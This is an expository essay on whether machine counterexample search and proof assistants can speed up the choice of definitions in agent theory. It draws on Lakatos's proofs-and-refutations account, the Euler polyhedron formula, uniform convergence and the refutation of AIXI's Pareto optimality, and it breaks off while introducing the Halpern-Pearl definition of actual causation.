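# Counterexample search as a test of candidate definitions in agent theory

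## The claim that failed proofs improve definitions

Agent theory is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, choose and represent the world. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, call it agent foundations. It starts from ideas that people use easily in conversation but cannot yet define precisely. The alignment researcher Alex Altair describes two of them in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. Optimization happens when something steers a system into a smaller region of its possible states. An agent is an entity that does something like maximizing a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) and has something like a model of the world and a boundary with inputs and outputs. Both ideas involve a goal, since steering has to be towards something.

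Altair hopes for a formulation that does for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies, but nobody has one. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it. In computer science, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) splits an agent into four components, including a goal specification, but leaves a rigorous model of how they interact to future research.

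Much of the work in agent theory consists of choosing definitions. Computer programs that find and check proofs have become very strong, and some researchers expect them to help with that choice indirectly. In their view, when a program tries and fails to prove something about a proposed definition, the way it fails shows what is wrong with the definition. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a similar pattern among human mathematicians long before such programs worked well.

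### Why the definition is often harder than the theorem

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* concerns the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Dovetail calls the conjecture "pre-formal". Nobody can prove or refute it without first defining "agent-like behaviour", "agent-like structure" and "probably", and careless definitions can make the formal version true for reasons unrelated to agents, or false because of an object nobody had in mind.

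Daniel Filan's bottle cap shows how this goes wrong. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, considers a candidate definition, meaning a precise condition proposed as the meaning of an informal idea. A system S optimizes an objective function f, on this definition, to the extent that f reaches much higher values than it would if S did not exist or did something random. Write f(with S) for the value reached when S is present and f(without S) for the value reached otherwise. The condition is then

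f(with S) ≫ f(without S).

Let f be the amount of water that stays in a bottle and let S be the cap. Without the cap the water evaporates or spills, so the condition holds and the cap counts as an optimizer. Most people would call it a rigid object that does no steering. This makes the cap a counterexample, meaning an object that the definition classifies wrongly by the standard of the idea it was meant to capture. Any theorem about "optimizers" in this sense would also apply to bottle caps.

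Other parts of mathematics share the difficulty. In the preface to his 1965 textbook *Calculus on Manifolds* (quoted in ^z's *StokesTheorem*, 2024), Michael Spivak argued that theorems should be easy and definitions hard, because definitions both replace vague notions with rigorous ones and provide the machinery for proofs. His example was the modern Stokes' theorem, whose proof is a routine computation once a chapter of difficult definitions is in place. Mathematicians could check those definitions by using them to recover the classical theorems, but agent theory has few old results to recover. Mathematicians also get little credit for definitions, which are worth "zero points" under the profession's unwritten rules, as Bessis describes them in *The fall of the theorem economy*.

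### Proof assistants, provers and model finders

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs, and which checks every step against the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, names Lean as the most popular among mathematicians. Isabelle is another proof assistant. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

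To a user, Lean looks like a text editor that strictly checks each step of a proof. A screenshot in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows fourteen lines of Lean. The first line loads the Mathlib library, and the next ones state that no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2. The proof then names the numerator and denominator of q and cites a fact from the library meant to show that they share no common factor. Lean underlines the citation in red because the step fails as written, and the author has to repair it before Lean will accept the theorem.

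Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but not that the statement is what the author meant. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds, one of which was that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Less careful projects show why this vetting matters. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, examined 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with accompanying Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

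A prover is a program that searches for proofs by itself. An early strong one was AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. *The Age of Proofs is over* (Rischel, 2024) describes it as a language model combined with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward. People translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof returned Lean proofs, some after three days of search. Together with a companion system for geometry, it reached silver-medal standard.

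A model finder, unlike a prover, looks for a counterexample. Its user supplies assumptions and a claimed conclusion, and the program searches for a small structure, called a countermodel, in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. It typically tries worlds with one object, then two, then three. If it finds no countermodel up to some size, the claim may still fail in a larger world, so an empty search is only mild evidence for the claim. Rischel expected provers and model finders to merge from the user's point of view, so that a mathematician would place the cursor on a statement, press a key, and get back a proof or a counterexample.

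Both tools need formal input, so informal definitions and proofs must first be rewritten in the language of a proof assistant. Until recently, this step, called formalization, took the most work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

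### The argument and its premises

After AlphaProof's result, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, suggested that good enough proof assistants could greatly speed up agent foundations, perhaps enough to make the difference between success and failure. Kosoy granted that the field involves more than solving formally stated problems, since much of it is "searching for the right formalizations", but added that obtaining proofs is "a critical arc in the loop". The loop presumably runs from a proposed definition to the theorems it should support, then to attempts to prove them, and back to a revised definition.

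A sceptic can accept that whole description and draw the opposite conclusion. If the hard part is producing definitions and statements, a tool that only proves statements is of no help with the hard part. The reply to the sceptic is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers judge a candidate definition by its verdicts on cases and by the theorems it supports.
2. A bad case is easy to check once somebody has found it.
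3. Machines find bad cases faster than people do.
4. So machines speed up the choice of definitions without making the choice.

Premise 1 describes what people in the field already do. Altair keeps a list of examples that any framework should clarify, including a ball rolling down a hill, an ideal gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and the entire universe. Altair also says that the purpose of formalizing a concept is to deduce further facts about it. Clarifying examples and deducing facts are close to Spivak's two jobs.

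The evidence for premise 3 is strong but slightly indirect. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao says that AI models are very good at going through long lists of problems to find the easy ones, which people find tedious. Looking for awkward cases of a new definition is similarly tedious. However, Erdős's conjecture was already exact. A machine can only look for a conflict between two formal statements, so anyone testing a new definition must also write down a requirement it should satisfy, such as that removing an optimizer's sensors makes it worse at its task. If a researcher cannot think of such a requirement, the machine cannot test the definition.

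This conclusion leaves the choice to people, and those who use the tools describe a similar division of labour. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, distinguishes autoformalization, in which an AI model writes the Lean code with little human input, from "semi-autoformalization", in which a human guides the definitions and statements. According to the essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026), its author needs to keep in mind only the statement, definitions and assumptions of a generated proof, not every line. Collas (2026) goes further and describes human understanding as the product of mathematics, and theorems, proofs and refutations as its residue.

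The speed-up depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to testing. Suppose a researcher spends three weeks devising a definition and one week testing it. Instant testing would then shorten the cycle by only a quarter, unless quick refutations also made the devising faster, for example by letting the researcher try cruder ideas. The gain would be dramatic only with something like this second effect.

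### Three signals from a formal attempt

When someone formalizes a definition and an expected theorem and runs the tools on them, the result can count against the definition in three ways.

One signal is a countermodel. Suppose somebody defines a sibling as a person with the same parents, and expects to prove that nobody is their own sibling. Any only child, Ann, refutes the theorem, because she has the same parents as herself. The repair is to write "another person with the same parents". Xena gives a similarly simple example from mathematics. A line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 refutes it. This is a misformalization, a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author intended, and the missing condition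 is that the numbers be positive. Countermodels are the firmest of the signals, because anyone can verify one by substitution. They prove that the definition and the expected theorem cannot both stand, but not which of the two to give up.

A proof may also be too easy. Suppose a railway defines a punctual train as one that never arrives late. A one-line proof then shows that every cancelled train is punctual, since a cancelled train never arrives. The cancelled train is a degenerate case, an extreme object that satisfies a definition but lacks the property the definition was meant to capture.

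A well-known failure of this type involves the definition of a goal. Suppose a system has a goal if its behaviour earns the highest possible total under some reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Under a reward function that gives zero to everything, every behaviour earns the maximum total of zero, so every system has a goal and the definition is vacuous. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) trace this observation to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng around 2000 on inferring rewards from behaviour, and remark that even a rock can be viewed as having the goal of rolling down a hill.

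Easy proofs need careful reading, though, because Spivak's ideal was that good definitions make proofs trivial. The zero-reward proof points to a flawed definition because it never uses any fact about the system. The proof of Stokes' theorem is also short, but it uses all of the theorem's definitions.

The remaining signal is a proof that gets stuck. Suppose two people share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece, and we want to prove that each gets at least half by their own valuation. The chooser does so by taking the piece they value more. For the cutter, the proof requires a cut into two pieces that the cutter values equally. No such cut exists if the cake has a cherry that can't be sliced and that the cutter values more than the rest of the cake combined. The stuck step shows that the definition of "cake" lacked a condition, namely that anyone can divide it into two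 pieces they value equally.

A stuck proof is also the least reliable signal, since the theorem may be true and the prover too weak, or the library may lack a fact that the proof needs. It is more informative when the prover is stronger. A successful proof can also be evidence that the definitions are right. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. Presumably a wrong definition would have blocked the proof.

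### Deciding that a case is bad

Premise 2, that a bad case is easy to check, conflates calculating whether an object satisfies the formal condition with judging whether the definition is wrong to include it. The argument assumes that a researcher faced with a strange case can tell whether it refutes the definition or only calls for an extra clause to exclude it. This assumption is the one most open to doubt in the argument.

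The thermostat is the standard test case for definitions of "agent", and sources disagree about whether it is one. *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has a category of simple reflex agents, and *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives the thermostat as a standard example. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the intuition that most people would not want to call it a true agent, because it merely reacts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes it because it compares temperatures without appraising what matters. If a model finder returned something equivalent to a thermostat, someone who follows the textbook would keep the definition, while someone who agrees with either 2026 paper would change it.

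Even a single group can treat similar cases differently. Many definitions of optimization cover any system with an attractor, a set of states towards which the system settles from a range of starting points. Dovetail "bite[s] this bullet" and calls attractors optimizers, but still holds that a bottle cap is not one. Both verdicts may well be right, but Dovetail did not reach them by calculation. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that its problems lack well-defined success criteria, and describes the task as finding definitions that become generally agreed.

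Abel and colleagues suspect that the problem is more basic than unsettled intuitions. They argue that none of four conditions for agency (having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting behaviour to pursue it) can be applied without first making an arbitrary choice, such as where to draw the boundary or which goals count as meaningful. If they are right, the question of whether the thermostat is an agent has no answer until someone makes those choices. They mention one way to make them, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful for explaining or predicting it. If researchers had an exact version of that rule, which Abel and colleagues leave to future work, they could test strange cases against it instead of against intuition.

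## Lakatos's account of how counterexamples change concepts

Imre Lakatos argued that a proof can be useful even when its conclusion is false, because if somebody finds a counterexample, the proof can show which concept the conclusion should have used. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) develops this idea through the history of a formula about solid shapes that mathematicians proved, refuted and repaired over most of the nineteenth century. It retells that history as a dialogue between a teacher and pupils, with the real events in the footnotes. Three more parts followed, beginning with *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, and a book, *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), came out after Lakatos's death.

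### The formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1750 that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a square pyramid gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

The proof in the dialogue comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published it in the 1810s. To follow it, we imagine the polyhedron as a hollow surface of thin rubber.

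1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. Only one face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, giving 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total still does not change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

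The flat network therefore had a total of 1, and the polyhedron had a total of 2.

Lakatos uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller claims, or lemmas, that people can attack separately. One pupil attacks the third lemma by removing a triangle from the middle of the network, which removes a face but no edge or vertex. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma but not the conjecture (the cube still satisfies the formula). A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. The teacher repairs the lemma by allowing only the removal of triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth boundary triangle also removes two edges but no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. In its final form, the lemma is only that some order of removal works.

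### Solids that break the formula

Global counterexamples soon follow. In 1812–13, Simon Lhuilier described a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. Its surface consists of the surfaces of two cubes, each contributing 2, so the total is 4.

Lhuilier also described a picture frame. Suppose its four bars meet in diagonal joints at the corners. Each joint has 4 vertices and each bar has 4 faces, which makes 16 vertices and 16 faces. Each bar has 4 long edges and each joint has 4 more, which makes 32 edges. Vertices minus edges plus faces is then 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

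The star polyhedron is older; Johannes Kepler drew it in 1619. Its faces are 12 five-pointed stars that pass through one another, and its total is −6. The table also includes two objects that come up later in the dialogue.

| Object | V | E | F | V − E + F | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | nowhere |
| Hollow cube | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | flattening |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | flattening |
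| Star polyhedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 | flattening |
| Small cube standing on a large one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | drawing diagonals |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | the pupils disagree |

### Five ways to respond

The simplest response to a counterexample is surrender, which means rejecting the conjecture as false and discarding its proof along with it. The teacher objects that the proof is still worth having because it breaks the conjecture into smaller claims, and compares it to Columbus, who didn't reach India but found something else of interest.

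A pupil called Delta prefers monster-barring, which saves the conjecture by redefining its terms. The class had taken a polyhedron to be a solid whose surface consists of polygons. Delta now calls it a surface made of polygons, so that the hollow cube becomes two polyhedra, one inside the other. Two triangular pyramids joined along an edge fit this new definition and give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, so Delta adds that exactly two polygons must meet at every edge. The star polyhedron passes that test, so Delta redefines "polygon" to forbid sides that cross. Delta then excludes the picture frame by requiring every point in space to lie on some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. That clause comes from an 1890 paper by Ernest de Jonquières, and Lakatos notes that it also excludes some ordinary solids with dents. Another pupil sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as anything for which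 V − E + F = 2, a definition Richard Baltzer had seriously suggested in 1860.

Exception-barring means accepting that the counterexamples are real and restricting the claim. One version excludes a list of exceptions, namely polyhedra with cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". Nobody can know that such a list is complete, and Lhuilier's omitted the joined pyramids, which Hessel noticed twenty years later. A more cautious version restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. This is too restrictive, since a cube with one face pushed in to form a hollow pyramid still satisfies the formula (9 − 16 + 9 = 2).

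In monster-adjustment, the defender counts the faces of the star polyhedron differently. Each star-shaped face has five triangular points, and if these count as separate faces, there are 60 faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, so 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Louis Poinsot used the star polyhedron against the formula in 1809, but by 1858 he was counting triangles and declared the formula true for star polyhedra as well. Both counts are correct, but they use different definitions of a face, and the conjecture had never specified one.

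The teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, is to find the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with one face removed can't be flattened without tearing. So the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be flattened after losing a face, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. The hollow cube, the joined pyramids and the star polyhedron are not simple either, so the condition found by studying the picture frame also excludes these three counterexamples.

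A pupil then puts a small cube on the middle of a larger cube's top face. This solid is simple, but its total is 3. The large cube's top face is now a ring, and one diagonal drawn across a ring does not cut it in two, so the second step fails. The teacher adds the condition that every diagonal cuts its face in two, and calls faces that meet this condition "simply connected". The theorem now covers simple polyhedra with simply connected faces.

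The picture frame shows why it is worth checking the steps as well as the formula. Without the diagonal joints, its front and back become ring-shaped faces, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame then satisfies the formula but breaks both conditions, so a program that searched only for violations of the formula would miss it.

### The cylinder and the hidden lemma

The cylinder has three faces (a top, a bottom and a curved side), two circular edges and no vertices. It is simple because the side and top can be stretched flat once the bottom is removed. A pupil called Gamma argues that its faces are also simply connected. A diagonal joins two vertices, so the cylinder has no diagonals, and it is vacuously true that every diagonal cuts its face in two. The cylinder therefore meets both conditions, but its vertices minus edges plus faces equals 1 instead of 2.

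Alpha, another pupil, protests that everyone had assumed there would be at least one diagonal. Lakatos calls an unstated assumption of this kind a hidden lemma. Once the assumption is explicit, the cylinder violates it and no longer counts against the theorem. But Alpha's wording is wrong, because it would also exclude every triangular pyramid, whose faces have no diagonals. Gamma's version, that diagonals can cut any non-triangular face into triangles, avoids this problem.

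The dialogue condenses this into three rules. The first is to try to prove and refute a conjecture at the same time. The second is to respond to a global counterexample by finding or adding a suitable lemma that it refutes, and making that lemma a condition of the theorem. The third is to check whether a local counterexample is also global.

### Uniform convergence

Lakatos's other detailed case comes from calculus. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, thinks it illustrates the method more clearly than the polyhedra do. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if continuous functions add up, term by term, to a limit f(x) at every x, then f is continuous. A counterexample already existed. The series

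sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

appears in Joseph Fourier's 1807 memoir on heat. Every term is continuous, but the sum is a straight line that climbs to π/2 as x approaches π and then jumps down to −π/2.

Niels Henrik Abel pointed out the exception in 1826 and retreated to power series, for which the theorem is safe. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to the proof. Let sₙ be the sum of the first n terms. To show that f(y) is close to f(x) when y is close to x, the proof uses

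|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ |f(y) − sₙ(y)| + |sₙ(y) − sₙ(x)| + |sₙ(x) − f(x)|

and tries to make each part on the right smaller than ε/3, where ε is any small positive number. The last part is small if n is large enough at x. With n fixed, the middle part is small for y near x, because sₙ is continuous. The first part is small if n is large enough at y, but here the proof breaks down. It has to fix n before y, and the n that y needs may grow without limit as y approaches x. This is what happens to Fourier's series near π.

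The proof works if the same n can be used for every point. This condition is uniform convergence, which means that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |f(x) − sₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all x. It is Lakatos's main example of a proof-generated concept, a concept defined by a condition that a proof turned out to require.

These dates weaken the argument that faster counterexamples mean faster definitions. Fourier's series was on record fourteen years before Cauchy's theorem, and Abel's objection came twenty-one years before Seidel's repair. A machine that found counterexamples instantly would have saved at most the five years between Cauchy and Abel. The slow part was going back to the proof, and a prover that got stuck on the term |f(y) − sₙ(y)| would have helped more with that than another counterexample.

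### Why a condition from the proof beats a patch

Gamma suggests that any lemma will do as long as the counterexample refutes it. Another pupil replies that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then take care of the cylinder. But drawing fifteen more circles around the cylinder's side gives it 17 edges and 18 faces, so it meets the 17-edge requirement, and the total is still 0 − 17 + 18 = 1 instead of 2. The condition about cutting faces into triangles excludes this cylinder as well, because the proof cannot proceed without it. A condition taken from the proof excludes every case in which that step fails, including cases nobody has thought of, and not just the known counterexample.

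A condition taken from the proof can also widen the concept to include new objects. Cauchy's argument works on a globe with a political map drawn on it, provided no country or sea is ring-shaped, although nobody would have called a globe a polyhedron beforehand. Lakatos concludes that the proof replaces the old concept with a new one, which is narrower in some respects and wider in others.

The new concept may be useful elsewhere. In the book, one stage of the method is to check the proofs of other theorems for the same condition. Uniform convergence passed this test. The physicist George Stokes found it independently, and Feferman notes that mathematicians also need it when they exchange a limit and an integral. A clause written only to exclude the picture frame would probably not recur in other proofs.

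However, the condition depends on which proof one has. Henri Poincaré later proved the formula with vector algebra, and his proof covers star polyhedra and even the cylinder, as Currie (1979) points out in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*. Analysing Poincaré's proof would have given a different definition from analysing Cauchy's. Lakatos therefore gives a reason to prefer either definition to a patch, but no reason to think that only one definition is right.

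### Does the account generalize?

Feferman admired the book but compared Lakatos to a musician who plays one tune on one instrument. Lakatos worked through only two cases in detail, and he credited Seidel with discovering the method in the 1840s, which leaves most of the history of mathematics unexplained. The book's editors added the second case, on calculus, in 1976 to answer mathematicians who suspected that the method suited only shapes one can picture, and it helps to answer them. Lakatos also limited his claim, saying that proofs improve concepts mainly in young, growing theories, and agent theory is young.

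Another objection is that many concepts did not come from counterexamples. Feferman mentions imaginary numbers and points at infinity, and also group theory and linear algebra, which mathematicians developed to organize large amounts of existing material. Lakatos's best reply is the "heuristic counterexample", an object that shows a theorem covers too little without contradicting it. This extends the account to more cases, but it hardly explains group theory. If agent theory is missing organizing concepts like these, refuting definitions faster will not produce them.

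Even sympathetic readers doubt how widely Lakatos's account applies. Brendan Larvor, in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, writes that refutations are rare in mathematics and almost absent from the twentieth century. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, says that working mathematicians' discussions of how to define a generalized smooth space look nothing like proofs and refutations. Since Larvor wrote, AI systems have begun to refute open conjectures, so refutations may become more common. But most of those conjectures were already exact, and refuting an exact conjecture need not change any concept.

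Feferman also observes that all of Lakatos's conjectures have the same form: every object that satisfies A also satisfies B. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. Dovetail's conjecture that agent-like behaviour *probably* comes with agent-like structure is harder to test than Lakatos's conjectures about polyhedra. To refute it, a critic would have to show that systems with the behaviour but not the structure are common, which requires a way to measure how common they are.

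### Whether formal proof fits the method

Lakatos would have been surprised to see the method used in support of proof assistants. His 1963 essay opens by attacking "formalism", by which he means identifying mathematics with formal systems. He argues that a formal system allows only two kinds of discovery. A machine can settle some questions by a dull routine, such as whether a supposed proof is valid, and the rest depend on insight and luck. Neither includes the reasoned improvement of guesses that the dialogue describes.

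Currie answers that a question can be important even if a machine can settle it, and that people can investigate formal systems with the same heuristic rules that Lakatos recommends for polyhedra. Feferman restates the method in ordinary logic. The conjecture is that A implies B. The proof is meant to show that A implies each of the lemmas A₁, …, Aₙ and that the lemmas together imply B. If an object satisfies A and all the lemmas but not B, the proof must have relied on a hidden lemma, Aₙ₊₁, which that object does not satisfy. The improved theorem is that A and Aₙ₊₁ together imply B.

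This restatement describes adding a condition Aₙ₊₁ but doesn't determine which condition to add, since many would make the theorem true. Convexity is one of them, but Lakatos rejected it as too cautious.

Finished formal proofs still differ from the proofs in the dialogue. A proof that Lean has accepted has no hidden lemmas, so no object can satisfy all its assumptions and violate its conclusion. Refutation can instead happen while somebody is still trying to construct the proof, when the checker rejects a step. Alpha's faulty condition, for example, would have caused trouble as soon as someone tried to apply the theorem to a triangular pyramid. Refutation can also happen when the finished theorem conflicts with something mathematicians already accept informally. Currie reports that Lakatos later allowed for this second possibility and called the informal result a "heuristic falsifier" of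 the formal theory.

Terms must also keep the same meaning throughout a formal proof, whereas their meanings change during the dialogue. Larvor concludes that mathematics needs both kinds of reasoning, although the two conflict. In practice, people can alternate, changing definitions only between attempts at a formal proof. Mathematicians have since proved the polyhedron formula in proof assistants.

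### Bar the monster or change the concept?

Lakatos's rules forbid dismissing a counterexample as a monster, but in the last part of the dialogue a pupil called Pi partly defends Delta. Pi argues that the early students of polyhedra never had picture frames in mind, and that for the solids they meant, the formula was true and the proof was sound. The critics had stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover new objects, and Delta wrote ever longer definitions only to keep its old meaning. Neither side had made a mistake about the solids, and no fact about the picture frame settles whether it is a polyhedron.

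Pi still favours stretching, because it led to more knowledge. Currie asks when the stretching should stop. With enough ingenuity, someone could define faces, edges and vertices for continuous functions and count the functions as polyhedra. Currie doubts that any general criterion can separate useful from silly stretching. The best available answer is that useful stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, which Currie calls "hardly a satisfactory answer".

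Lakatos's account does suggest a method, which is to try both admitting and barring the counterexample and compare the theorems. Admitting the picture frame led to a better formula. For a surface in one piece with simply connected faces and g tunnels, V − E + F = 2 − 2g, which gives 2 for a cube and 0 for the frame. The old formula survives as the case g = 0. Barring the frame would have left only the old formula. However, the researcher learns which choice was better only after doing much of the mathematics. Faster provers would help most here, by speeding up the work of deriving the consequences of two rival definitions.

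The comparison also requires a proof to start from. Filan's bottle cap refutes a definition of "optimizer" that had no theorem, so there is no failed proof step to examine and no lemma to incorporate. Someone who wants to exclude the cap can only add a clause to the definition, as Delta did. On Lakatos's account, it is better to first find something worth proving about optimizers, attempt the proof, and see whether the cap makes it fail. If it doesn't, there may be no reason to exclude the cap.

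### What a philosopher's history can establish

Lakatos's dialogue is a "rational reconstruction", a version of history tidied to bring out the reasons for each change, and he did not claim that it reports events exactly as they happened. In one footnote he admits that a pupil's account is historically false, and adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". Most historians would say that the reconstructions are caricatures of the history. Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, in *Kneebone and Lakatos*, explain that philosophers of Lakatos's school look for mathematical reasons behind mathematical change, while historians also consider individuals, institutions and outside pressures.

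Lakatos later decided that Cauchy had made no mistake in the calculus case, because Cauchy was reasoning about a number line that contained infinitely small quantities, where the theorem is true. Feferman rejects this reading, arguing that Cauchy had no coherent theory of such quantities and that the modern theory depends on logical ideas foreign to Cauchy's time. If Lakatos's second reading is right, Seidel moved Cauchy's proof to a different theory rather than repairing it, and the method loses its clearest example.

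Whoever is right about Cauchy, anyone can check that the proof fails for Fourier's series and that uniform convergence repairs it. The examples therefore show that analysing a broken proof can produce a good definition, but not how often it does, because Lakatos chose cases that ended well and histories of mathematics rarely record counterexamples that produced nothing useful. The examples also don't show that Abel would have found uniform convergence in 1826 by following Lakatos's rules. Currie thinks Lakatos should have relied less on history and defended the rules on their own merits. One way to do that is to run the rules on a computer, and researchers have since written programs modelled on Lakatos's methods.

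## Agent-theory definitions refuted by hand

Researchers have refuted several definitions in agent theory by hand. Five cases show which flaws occur in practice and how people repaired them. For each, we can ask whether a program could have found the counterexample sooner. In two of the five, the theorem was true and only the definition was flawed, unlike in Lakatos's cases.

### Pareto optimality

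Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest weighted average reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison.

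It is hard to say in what sense AIXI is the best agent, since a policy built for one particular environment will usually beat it there. Hutter's answer was Pareto optimality, an idea from economics. Let V(π, ν) be the reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less. Then π is Pareto optimal if there is no policy π′ such that

V(π′, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) in every environment ν, and V(π′, ν) > V(π, ν) in at least one.

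AIXI is Pareto optimal, because a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted average value than AIXI, and AIXI's is the highest possible. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives this proof, with the caution that Pareto optimality is only a necessary condition for being optimal.

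The condition turned out to be much weaker than that. Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything useful. Suppose some policy π′ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must differ somewhere, so there is a history after which π takes some action a and π′ takes another. Consider an environment that produces exactly this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is a and 0 forever if it is not. A program can generate this environment, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. π does better than π′ in it, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment", and every policy has one against each rival.

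Hutter's original theorem is still true, and its proof uses the fact that AIXI maximizes the average. Someone who checked whether the proof was suspiciously easy would have found nothing wrong. The flaw in the definition appears only when one looks for a policy that is *not* Pareto optimal. Anyone can try the same kind of search on a new definition with very little effort.

The natural replacement is the weighted average, which theorists call Legg–Hutter intelligence. AIXI scores highest by construction, but the weights depend on the programming language used to measure how simple each environment is. Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives nearly all of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An AIXI that uses these weights follows the chosen policy unless it expects almost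 no reward from it. The choice of language can therefore bring AIXI's score close to the minimum, or bring the score of an agent that does nothing close to the maximum.

Other replacements also have problems. One requires an agent to eventually act optimally in every environment, which no policy can do. A weaker one requires only that the agent's average shortfall shrink to zero. An agent can achieve this with extra exploration, but also by entering a trap where no action makes any difference. Leike and Hutter end by asking what a good criterion would be.

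In Lakatos's terms this was surrender, though they gave up the definition rather than the theorem. They could also have tried something closer to lemma-incorporation, by restricting the theory to environments where an agent can always get back to any earlier situation. The buddy environments and the rigged language both rely on a mistake that the agent can never undo, and Leike and Hutter note that in a class of environments without such traps, a sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent does eventually act optimally. But this restriction would exclude most of real life, where some mistakes are permanent.

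### Actual causes

Formal accounts of blame and responsibility need a definition of when one event actually caused another. Lawyers use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates its weakness with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it.

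Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test in 2001. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that link them. An event X is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and two conditions hold:

- There is a contingency, meaning an imagined setting of some of the other variables, under which changing X would change the outcome.
- Under that contingency, with X as it actually was, the outcome still occurs, and it still occurs if any variables outside the contingency return to their actual values.

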